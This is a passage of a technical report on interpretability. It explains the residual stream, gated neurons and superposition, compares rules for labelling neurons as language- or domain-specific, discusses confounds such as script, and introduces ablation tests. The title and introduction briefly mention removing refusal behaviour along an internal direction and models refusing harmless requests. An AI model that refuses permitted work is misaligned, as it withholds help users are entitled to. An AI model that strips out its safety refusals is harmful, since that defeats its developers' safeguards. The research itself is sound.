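# Profiling neurons by domain and removing behaviours from language models by directional ablation

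## Neurons, directions and ablation in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts. The engineers who build a model therefore know what arithmetic it performs, but they generally do not know which part accounts for which ability. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the numbers inside the network while it runs and by changing them.

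Two techniques work on a trained model without retraining it. The first sorts neurons, the small computing units inside the model, by the kind of text they respond to. A researcher runs the model on categories of text such as Chinese prose, program code and biology questions, records which neurons become active, and separates those that respond mainly to one category from those that respond to several or all. The second technique removes a behaviour, such as refusing requests. The researcher looks for a direction in the model's internal state that is associated with the behaviour and deletes the part of the state that lies along it.

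Interpretability researchers take up these tasks mostly to learn how a network organises what it has learned, for instance whether it processes Chinese and Arabic text with the same machinery. Auditors, who examine models for risks, need more than tests, which can show that a model has a capability but cannot confirm that it lacks one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the cases where examining a model's internals is most needed. Developers would like to correct habits such as answering Spanish questions in English or refusing harmless requests, without paying to retrain the model. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) also mentions pruning, which means removing units from a model to make it more efficient.

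### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table called the embedding matrix maps each token to a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the model then handles one vector per token position. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions, so the vector at the word "it" can take in information from a noun several words back. The feed-forward block, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

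Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer around this fact and called the running vector the residual stream. Write e for the embedding at one token position, a₁ for what the attention block of the first layer adds there, m₁ for what its feed-forward block adds, and so on up the stack. After three layers the stream is

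h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

and deeper models only lengthen the sum. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score for every vocabulary entry, and converts the scores into probabilities. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step at each block. For a fixed input it acts almost like a constant factor, so most analyses set it aside.)

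Researchers say that a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds the result of its computation back. The stream itself does no processing, so what layer 5 adds is still there at layer 30 unless a block in between subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this, since their output is close to the negative of what they read. The techniques in this report are possible because the stream is a sum, which lets researchers work out what any single component contributed and remove it.

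### The feed-forward neuron

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons side by side, typically about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. In the simplest design a neuron is a pair of weight vectors, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, define it: a vector of input weights k and an output vector v. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with k, which is large when the stream points the same way as k. A fixed nonlinear function then acts on that number. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation, s, and the neuron adds s times v to the stream. The whole block, with n neurons, adds

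s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

apart from a constant term that some designs include. Training fixes v once and for all, and only s changes from one input to the next. So a neuron can do just one thing to the stream, which is to push it along v by a larger or smaller amount. One can even get a rough idea of what the push does by multiplying v by the unembedding matrix and looking at which tokens gain. For some neurons the list is a family of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media".

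Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, add a gate. Each neuron then has a third weight vector, g, and its activation is a product of two numbers:

s = SiLU(x·g) × (x·k)

where x is the stream as the block receives it. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU: it returns large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones nearly to zero. Suppose the gate's dot product is 2, which SiLU turns into about 1.76, and the input dot product is 0.5. The activation is then 0.88. If the input dot product is −0.5 instead, the activation is −0.88, and the neuron pushes the stream just as hard the opposite way along v. In a gated model, then, a neuron can be strongly active with a negative sign, and anyone who counts how often it "fires" must first decide whether to look at the gate or at the size of the product.

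The word "neuron" has a second meaning in the literature. Haider and colleagues, for example, use it for a single coordinate of the hidden state that a layer passes on. Such a coordinate has no input weights or output vector of its own, so a finding about one kind of neuron may not hold for the other.

### Directions

A direction is a vector of length one in the residual stream. Its dot product with the stream's current state measures how far that state extends in that direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to such directions, so that the dot product is high when the concept is present in the text, and adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. A familiar early example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

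Researchers dispute how widely the hypothesis applies. The strong version is that every concept is a direction, and the weak version is that only some are. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, and they treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also caution that finding one direction that controls refusal does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

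A direction does not have to coincide with a neuron either. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains part of the reason using the idea of a privileged basis. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, because one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's outputs. A rotation inside the feed-forward block would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. It therefore makes much more sense to ask what a particular feed-forward neuron responds to than to ask the same of a single coordinate of the stream. Each neuron's output vector does have a direction in the stream, but the direction of a concept may be produced jointly by many neurons and attention heads, each of which adds a little along it while pointing mostly elsewhere.

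### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The other part of the reason is that a single neuron often serves several concepts. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and changing its activation affects what the model does with each of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context.

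The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colour. Suppose that only two numbers are available to store amounts of red, green and blue. Three directions at right angles to each other do not fit into a plane, but three directions 120 degrees apart do:

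red = (1, 0)
green = (−1/2, √3/2)
blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

We read off the amount of a colour by taking the dot product of the stored state with that colour's direction and setting negative results to zero. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, which become 0. Red and green together are stored as (1/2, √3/2), which gives 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so the result has the right two colours but at half strength. With all three colours at full strength the vectors cancel, so white is stored as (0, 0), the same as black. Other mixtures also share a state. For example, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) are both stored as (1/3, 0). The scheme works only when at most two of the three colours are present.

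Real networks would also need few concepts to be present at any one time (sparsity) and would need to tolerate some interference between them. They have more room than the colour plane suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement emerge in very small networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

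Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It would produce polysemantic neurons, but other causes might too. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and co-workers in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Whatever its cause, overlap means that deleting one feature can also affect others. Suppose the two coordinates of the colour plane are two neurons. The first is non-zero for all three colours and the second for green and blue, so both are polysemantic and neither is "the green neuron". Erasing green completely by zeroing neurons requires zeroing both, which also erases red and blue. Subtracting each state's component along the green direction instead removes green but leaves pure red and pure blue with three-quarters of their former readings. They lose the other quarter because the directions overlap,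 and the loss would be smaller if the directions were closer to perpendicular.

### Ablation, and three different claims

Ablation means removing a part of the model, such as a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction, and running the model again to see what fails. Removing a neuron usually means holding its activation at zero, or at its average over some set of texts. The experimenter picks a measure F, such as the probability of the correct answer, and compares its value in the normal and altered runs. If ablation lowers F, the part was necessary for that task in that model.

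Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, favour such experiments because they test predictions that can fail. One such prediction is that ablating curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and that ablating more selective neurons will lower it more. No experiment could refute the claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network. They also propose comparing two ablations, one of single selective neurons and one of a direction spread across many neurons. If the second does more harm, the network relies more on the distributed direction than on the single neurons.

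Ablation shows what a particular trained network depends on, but not whether a network has to develop the part that was removed, because training shaped the rest of the network around that part. Removing a neuron may also change nothing if another neuron does the same work, and later layers sometimes compensate for a loss (self-repair), so the absence of a drop in performance is weaker evidence than a drop. Even a drop can mislead, because later layers may rarely receive a zero from that part in normal operation, and some of the damage may come from the unusual input.

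Ablation addresses only one of three claims that people often confuse. If a neuron is far more active on Chinese text than on anything else, recorded activations are enough to show that it *responds* to Chinese. They don't show that the neuron affects the output, because a later layer might cancel everything it writes, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If a probe, a simple classifier that takes the residual stream as its input, can identify the language of the text almost without error, the language is *readable* from the stream, but the model itself may not use this information. Ablation tests whether the model *needs* the neuron, or the direction along which the probe finds the language, by removing it and measuring what changes.

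A neuron can also be necessary for a domain without responding selectively to it. One that is indispensable for Chinese may be just as active on English and code, so a search for selectively active neurons would miss it. If ablating a neuron ruins every kind of text equally, the neuron is necessary to the model, but not specifically for Chinese. Researchers therefore have to report an ablation's effect on other categories as well as on the intended one.

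Sorting neurons by category supports claims about which neurons respond to which category. A direction found by comparing the model's states with and without a behaviour initially supports only the claim that the behaviour can be read from those states. Researchers can claim that the model needs the neurons or the direction only after they have removed the neurons or direction in question and measured the loss.

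## Recording activations and sorting neurons into shared and specific groups

Profiling a model's neurons produces a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each category of text. Each cell holds a number that summarises how active the neuron was on that category. A scoring rule then labels each neuron, for example as "specific to Chinese" or "shared". *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counted about 352,000 neurons in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 2.29 million in the largest. The labels depend on the network and on the researcher's choices, which begin before the model processes any text.

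### Choosing categories and running the model

Tang and colleagues used seven languages as categories: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from languages to domains in models that accept images along with text. Its categories were everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared English, code, Spanish and Chinese at one level, and four groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, at another.

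Researchers must also choose which texts to run through the model. Tang and colleagues sampled Wikipedia articles, 100 million tokens for each language. Such a sample is large and natural, but Wikipedias in different languages also cover different topics, so a neuron that responds to Vietnamese place names could be mistaken for one that responds to the Vietnamese language. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, avoided this problem by giving the model the same test items in ten languages, all translations of an English original. This method doesn't work for subject categories, because a biology question can't be translated into a history question. Researchers can match only outward features of the questions, such as length and format.

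Each category should also supply a large and roughly equal amount of text. Huo and colleagues used around 20 million tokens per domain for one of their models. With small samples, a neuron can look selective by chance. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, regardless of category, and the sample has 10,000 tokens from each of four categories. About one time in eight, such a neuron will fire in exactly one of the four and appear perfectly specific.

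The model then processes the texts without generating any of its own. A hook, which is a small piece of code attached to each feed-forward block, copies the activations as the block computes them. Storing hundreds of thousands of values for each of millions of tokens would be impractical, so the code keeps running totals for each neuron and category. When a batch contains prompts of different lengths, the software extends the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens, which must be left out of the totals.

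### What to record, and at which tokens

The two usual summaries of a neuron's activity are its firing rate, the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero, and its mean absolute activation, the average size of its activation regardless of sign. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere has a firing rate of 1%, while a neuron with an activation of 0.1 on every token has a firing rate of 100%, but both have a mean of 0.1. The firing rate doesn't measure how strong the activations are, and a few extreme values can dominate the mean.

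Tang and colleagues tried both kinds of summary in LLaMA-2, and firing rates gave cleaner groups. When they used mean activation values instead, switching off the neurons found for one language also damaged others. For instance, switching off the Indonesian neurons damaged Spanish. Armstrong and colleagues did obtain clean language groups from mean sizes, but they worked with other models and recorded a different quantity inside the neuron. The LLaMA-2 comparison therefore does not show that mean sizes give worse groups in general.

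A researcher must also decide which tokens to include. Tang et al., Huo et al. and Armstrong et al. all included every token. Wang et al. recorded only the last token of the prompt, because the model produces its answer there and because, they argued, the states at earlier tokens capture incomplete meaning. Recording every token shows which neurons take part in processing Spanish text, for example, while recording only the last token shows which neurons are active when the model is about to answer a question in Spanish. When Wang et al. checked whether the neurons inactive at the last token were also inactive earlier in the prompt, they found that fewer than 0.8% of them had been inactive at every token.

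### What the gate changes

In a gated model, "above zero" can refer to the gate value, SiLU(x·g), or to the activation, which is the gate value times a second factor, x·k. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that OLMo models use this design, as Llama does, and that Gemma models use a close variant. Tang and colleagues treat a neuron as active when its gate value is positive and ignore the second factor. Armstrong and colleagues record the size of the whole product as it enters the block's output matrix.

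Counting how often the gate value is positive is more useful for comparing languages than counting how often the product is positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports both rates for seven languages. The gate value was positive about 25% of the time, with a roughly threefold gap between the most and least active languages. The product was positive about 50% of the time in every language, since the second factor can flip the sign either way. When every rate is close to one half, a score that compares firing rates across languages has almost no differences to detect. Picking neurons by the sign of the product instead of the gate made the rules based on firing rates lose 74–90% of their selectivity in a later masking test.

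A neuron's contribution to the residual stream depends on its gate value multiplied by a second factor, so a neuron with a negative gate value can still contribute. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, so a neuron with a gate input of −1 and a second factor of 4 has an activation of about −1.08. A neuron with a gate input of 1 and a second factor of 0.5 has an activation of only about 0.37. The usual count, which is based on the gate value, treats the second neuron as active and the first as inactive, even though the first has the larger activation in magnitude.

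*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* therefore drops the on/off count and compares the full range of gate values. For two languages a and b it computes the overlap

overlap(a, b) = ∫ min(q_a(v), q_b(v)) dv

where q_a(v) is the probability density of the gate value v on text in language a. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions coincide and 0 if they do not touch. The procedure divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It selects the neuron if even that largest overlap is below a threshold, and it assigns the neuron to the smaller group. The result can be a single language or a cluster such as Chinese and Japanese.

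This procedure also finds neurons whose gate value is positive for all languages but distinctly higher for one, or negative for all languages but in a separate range for one. Of the English neurons it selected, 63–72% had a negative average gate value on English text, so no rule based on positive gate values could have found them. If a firing-rate rule finds few English neurons, its definition of "active" may be part of the cause. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which uses a firing-rate score as a baseline, states its definition for the same reason.

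### Entropy of the firing rates

Write f₁, …, f_K for a neuron's firing rates on K categories. These rates do not add up to one, so each is first divided by their sum:

p_c = f_c / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)

The score is the entropy of the resulting proportions:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

H is 0 for a neuron that fires on only one category, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all the rates are equal. A neuron that fires equally often on two categories and never on the others scores ln 2, or about 0.69, however many categories there are. Tang and colleagues introduced this score for languages and called it language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Huo and colleagues applied it to domains as domain activation probability entropy (DAPE). Both papers treat a neuron with a low score as specific.

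Dividing by the sum removes the neuron's overall activity level from the score. A neuron that almost never fires can easily have a low entropy, as Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, so the score needs an activity filter. Tang and colleagues pooled the firing rates of all neurons in all languages, took the 95th percentile as a threshold, and required a neuron to exceed it in at least one language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of all tokens in some language.

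Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, describe the steps for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 21 languages. They first discard every neuron that fails the activity filter. From the rest they take the lowest-scoring neurons, between 1% and 5% depending on the experiment. If they selected by score first, nearly silent neurons would fill many of the places and then be removed by the filter. Finally, they assign each selected neuron to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the 95th percentile. A "specific" neuron may therefore belong to more than one language, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes.

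Researchers have applied the method to other kinds of data with different settings. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) uses it for classes of sound. Its first filter discards only the least active 5% of neurons, and its final step keeps the top 5% by firing rate on the given class. Huo and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy separately in the image encoder, the connecting module and the language model, because activation patterns differ between modules. A single ranking could have selected mostly neurons from whichever module has lower entropies overall.

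### The set rule

Wang and colleagues use no score at all. They take one test item in all its translations and check whether the neuron's activation at the last token is above zero. With a_c for the activation on the version in language c, the neuron is

- all-shared if a_c > 0 for every c,
- non-activated if a_c ≤ 0 for every c,
- specific if a_c > 0 for exactly one c,
- partial-shared in all remaining cases.

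The label applies only to that item, so to describe a whole task, they computed the percentage of neurons with each label in a layer and averaged it over the items. They did this mainly with BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions, on logical inference, factual recall and a knowledge-editing task. Factual recall produced more partial-shared and specific neurons, while the other tasks produced far more all-shared ones.

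Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that almost no neuron kept the same label across all items of a task, and they concluded that a neuron's type is sensitive to the meaning of the input. The finding counts against treating "specific" as a fixed property of a neuron. However, if the rule takes only one yes-or-no reading per language, labels would often change even if the neuron's tendency to activate in each language stayed the same, as the worked example below shows.

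*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) adapts the rule to a whole corpus by counting a neuron as active for a language only if its activation is above zero throughout every sentence. It applies no further filter, so the groups are large and overlap heavily.

### Domain share

Armstrong and colleagues start from mean sizes. If M_c is a neuron's mean absolute activation on category c, its domain share for that category is

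share_c = M_c / (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_K + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron without any preference has a share of 1/K for each category, which is 0.25 with four categories. Armstrong and colleagues say that a neuron has a strong domain preference if its largest share exceeds 0.60.

They also exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest mean activation over all categories, which is about 459 of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Mistral-7B. These neurons are highly active on every kind of text, and switching them off harms performance on all of it. If a few of them got into the Spanish group, masking that group would cause a large loss on Spanish text for reasons unrelated to Spanish. The entropy recipe filters out neurons that are hardly ever active, while domain share has no such filter beyond ε.

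### Four neurons under three rules

Consider four invented neurons with the following firing rates. The entropies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Neuron | English | Code | Spanish | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

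Neuron B's rates add up to 0.66, so the proportions are 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.91. Each of the small ones contributes about 0.106 to the entropy and the large one 0.087, for a total of 0.40. Neuron D's rates are exactly one twentieth of B's, so its proportions and entropy are the same, although B fires on most Chinese tokens and D fires on only 3% of them.

We can't take the lowest 1% of four neurons, so we call a neuron specific if its entropy is below 0.70, just above the value for two equal categories. We also use the activity threshold of 0.515 from LLaMA-2. By these criteria, B is specific to Chinese. D's entropy is low enough, but it fails the activity filter. A and C have entropies that are too high.

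For the set rule the example has to simplify more, because firing rates are averages and the rule needs single readings. If we count a neuron as active in a category when its rate there is above 0.10, A is all-shared, B is specific, C is partial-shared and D is non-activated. The real rule would give less tidy results. Suppose that A fires on the last token with probability 0.50 in each category, independently of the others. It is then all-shared on only one item in sixteen and non-activated on another one in sixteen. On a quarter of the items it is specific to some category, and on the remaining five-eighths it is partial-shared. B is specific to Chinese on 56% of the items and non-activated on 38%. (Translations of the same sentence would probably make the readings agree more often than this.)

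Domain share depends on the size of activations, which firing rates do not measure. If we assume, for simplicity, that a neuron has the same activation whenever it fires and zero otherwise, its shares equal the proportions above. Neuron A has a share of 0.25 in every domain and C has 0.44 for both Spanish and Chinese, so neither reaches the 0.60 threshold. B and D each have a share of 0.91 for Chinese, so they pass.

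| Neuron | Entropy with activity filter | Set rule (simplified) | Domain share above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not specific | all-shared | not specific |
| B | specific to Chinese | specific | specific to Chinese |
| C | not specific | partial-shared | not specific |
| D | fails the activity filter | non-activated | specific to Chinese |

In a gated model D would probably not pass, because a neuron with a negative gate value still has some activation. Suppose the activation has size 1 when the gate is positive and 0.1 when it is negative. B's share for Chinese then falls from 0.91 to 0.64, and D's falls to 0.30, just above the 0.25 of a neuron with no preference. D's gate is so rarely positive that most of its total activation comes from negative gate values, which occur in every domain. This may be why domain share can work without an explicit activity filter in gated models, though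 a neuron that is close to zero on nearly all text could still get through.

Neuron C shows a difference between the rules that is unrelated to simplification. If two categories share a neuron equally, each has a share of at most 0.50, so the neuron cannot count as specific under domain share with a threshold of 0.60. It can still count as specific under the entropy score. With seven languages, the maximum score is ln 7, or 1.95, and a neuron that fires equally on Chinese and Japanese alone scores 0.69, which is low enough to count as specific to both.

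### How far the groups depend on thresholds and category lists

If we make small changes to the settings, raising the entropy limit to 1.10 and lowering the activity threshold to 0.35, C becomes specific to both Spanish and Chinese. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy score to eleven programming languages and English in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, and they describe it as highly dependent on its thresholds. The 95th percentile of firing rates was 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B. The default settings gave groups of different sizes, which made the languages hard to compare. The researchers therefore selected the same number of neurons for each language, around 400, so the size of a group no longer reflects anything about the language.

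Published neuron groups for the same language in the same model also differ widely. *Language Arithmetics* used the lowest 1% of scores among 21 languages, and its overlap counts imply about 420 Afrikaans neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement*, by several of the same researchers, used the lowest 5% among 12 languages and a different corpus, and lists 2,581. Changing the scoring rule also has a large effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* applied the entropy score and its own overlap score to Llama-3.1-8B with the same seven languages. The entropy score selected 4,587 neurons and the overlap score selected 2,972, but only 989 were in both sets.

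A study can also use one threshold to describe neurons and another to choose which ones to mask. Armstrong and colleagues report how many neurons exceed a share of 0.60, but they mask the top 2% of neurons for each category, whatever their share. Their four language-level groups hardly overlap, so together they contain almost 8% of all neurons. At most 1.14% of the neurons in any model exceed 0.60, so most of the neurons they mask don't meet the researchers' own definition of strongly selective.

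Whether a neuron counts as specific depends as much on the list of categories as on the thresholds. If we drop Spanish from the example, C's rates become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. Its share for Chinese rises to 0.80 and its entropy falls to 0.64, so domain share now classifies C as specific to Chinese, even though it also responds to Spanish. If we instead keep Spanish and add Japanese, and B fires on half of the Japanese tokens, B's share for Chinese drops from 0.91 to 0.52, which is below the threshold, and its entropy rises from 0.40 to 0.91. The neurons themselves are the same in both cases, but their classifications change because "specific to Chinese" means specific relative to the other categories on the list.

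Chinese is the clearest real example of how the choice of languages affects which neurons count as specific to one language. The overlap score places 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B in clusters of several languages, and 57.6% in the cluster of Chinese and Japanese. Many of the neurons in that cluster would presumably have counted as specific to Chinese if Japanese had not been on the list. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* covers 12 languages, including Afrikaans but not Dutch. In the 21-language study by Gurgurov and colleagues, 59% of the Afrikaans neurons were also Dutch neurons, so some of the Afrikaans neurons in the 12-language study probably respond to Dutch too.

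Under the set rule, part of the growth in the partial-shared group follows from the definitions. Wang and colleagues compared lists of three, five, seven and nine languages and found that the group grew with the length of the list, which they described in a heading as more languages encouraging greater sharing. But a partial-shared neuron is active for at least two languages and inactive for at least one, so once a neuron is in the group, adding languages cannot remove it. The growth would occur in any network, so it is not evidence that languages encourage one another to share neurons.

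Studies disagree on whether related languages share more neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues, using the entropy score and all tokens, found that Swedish and Danish had 290 neurons in common, about three-quarters of each group. Wang and colleagues, using the set rule and the last token, found that in the upper layers German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French. The studies also used different models, so the rules may not explain the whole disagreement.

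### When a category stands for something else

Two categories of prompts nearly always differ in ways other than the intended one. Such a difference is a confound if it goes along with the intended difference and could produce the same neuron groups by itself. Armstrong and colleagues found one in a pilot experiment. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from different subjects, with the answer options, and looked at the state at the final token. The states clustered by the letter the model was about to give as its answer instead of by the content of the question. If B had happened to be the correct answer more often in the biology questions, a neuron that promotes the letter B could have been classified as a biology neuron. For the main study, they removed the options and the word "Answer:" and averaged over all tokens of the question.

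Prompt length is another source of error. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that some feed-forward neurons encode a token's position in the text. If the code prompts are 40 tokens long and the English prompts 400, neurons that respond to early positions will have a higher average on code. Armstrong and colleagues cut all their language-level texts into segments of exactly 512 tokens, which gives every category the same mix of positions. Recording only the last token does not remove the problem, because its position still differs between categories. It also makes the averages depend on which token comes last, for instance if one category's prompts all end in a question mark and another's in a bracket.

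Categories may also share vocabulary. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons they had identified for Chinese and Japanese were the same, and they suspected this was because the two writing systems share characters. Programming languages share words like "if", "for", "while" and "return". Kargaran and colleagues had trouble isolating neurons for C# and Java, the two languages whose internal states in Llama 3.1 aligned best with those of the others. Armstrong and colleagues found the largest overlap among their subject groups between biomedicine and elementary science, at most 1.6% of the two groups combined, and attributed it to the biology in both.

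Two categories may overlap in this way because they really need the same processing. The overlap is a problem when the researcher wants to separate two properties that occur together in the texts. For example, a text about Danish customs can be written in Danish. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) applies the entropy score once to languages and once to cultures, then removes from each culture's list every neuron that is also on the list for its language. The resulting list is a cautious estimate, because this step also discards neurons that respond to both the culture and the language.

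The most serious confound for the work on languages is script. Chinese text differs from English text in its characters as well as its grammar and vocabulary, and neurons that respond to the characters would pass every test described so far. To separate script from the other differences, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, took the same sentences in many languages and used software to rewrite those in non-Latin scripts in Latin letters, once with accents and similar marks and once without. They then selected neurons by the entropy score for each version and compared the groups by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

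In Llama-3.2-1B, the neuron groups for the native and romanised versions of a language typically had a similarity below 0.3, although they should have been nearly the same if the neurons tracked language. Even romanised Hindi with accents and romanised Hindi without them had largely different groups. The similarity between the groups for romanised text and the English group was close to zero, so the model does not simply process romanised Hindi as if it were English.

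Shuffling the words within each sentence, by contrast, destroys much of the grammar but keeps the script and the words. After shuffling, the neuron groups stayed moderately to highly similar to the originals, and for languages with distinctive scripts the similarity often exceeded 0.7. Both results held in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so it is unlikely that the groups for romanised text differed only because the models failed to understand it.

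A minority of neurons appeared in both the native and the romanised groups. In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity between the groups rose modestly in the middle layers, to a peak of about 0.3. These shared neurons are better candidates for responding to the language itself. The recordings don't support calling the rest "language neurons". Neuron B, which fires on 60% of Chinese tokens and almost never on the other categories, could be responding to the Chinese language or to Chinese characters. Running the model on romanised Chinese would help distinguish the two.

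## Testing a neuron group by switching it off

A profile might list, for example, the neurons that respond to Chinese text. To test whether the model depends on them, a researcher switches the group off, measures performance on every category, and compares the result with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This test is necessary because how strongly a neuron responds to a category is a poor guide to its importance. Researchers learned this from image classifiers before anyone sorted the neurons of large language models by language.

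### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, gave every unit of an image classifier a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its mean over the other classes. A unit with means of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. The researchers then held one unit at a time at zero and recorded how much the network's loss rose.

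They compared the units' rankings by selectivity and importance using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the CIFAR-10 network, more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

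Tests on single units can mislead, however, when several units have the same function. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study by Amjad and co-workers, who confirmed the result for single units but found evidence against it when they removed many units together. It also cites Zhou and co-workers, who found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class the unit preferred. Accuracy on other classes often rose, so overall accuracy barely changed. Both findings are reasons to mask whole groups and to measure each category separately.

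To find out whether a network has to develop selective units at all, which ablation cannot show, Leavitt and Morcos intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that the network minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In one network, Leavitt and Morcos cut mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% loss. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. In the penalised networks, selectivity also fell in combinations of units, so it had not merely moved there from single units.

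These were image classifiers, and the results for language are mixed. Leavitt and Morcos review one study that found that units selective for linguistic features mattered more than others, and another that got equivocal results from removing a well-known "sentiment neuron". Selectivity therefore doesn't show whether a group of neurons is important, and each group needs its own test.

### Masking a group and reading the damage matrix

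Masking starts from a list of neurons, for example the 2% with the highest domain share for Chinese. Armstrong and colleagues reuse the recording hooks to set the activations of the listed neurons to zero at every token position. The weights stay the same, so removing the hooks restores the model.

The researchers then run the masked model on text from every category and compute its negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the NLL rises by one nat, the geometric mean of these probabilities has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

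Removing any few thousand neurons does some harm. To isolate the harm that is particular to the group, the researchers subtract the NLL under a second mask with equally many random neurons:

damage(A → B) = NLL on B with A's neurons masked − NLL on B with random neurons masked

Suppose the NLL on Chinese text is 2.50 in the intact model, 2.58 with random neurons masked and 4.08 with the Chinese neurons masked. The damage is 1.50. Repeating this for each mask and each category of text gives the damage matrix. An invented one might look like this:

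| Masked neurons | English text | Code | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Code | 0.03 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
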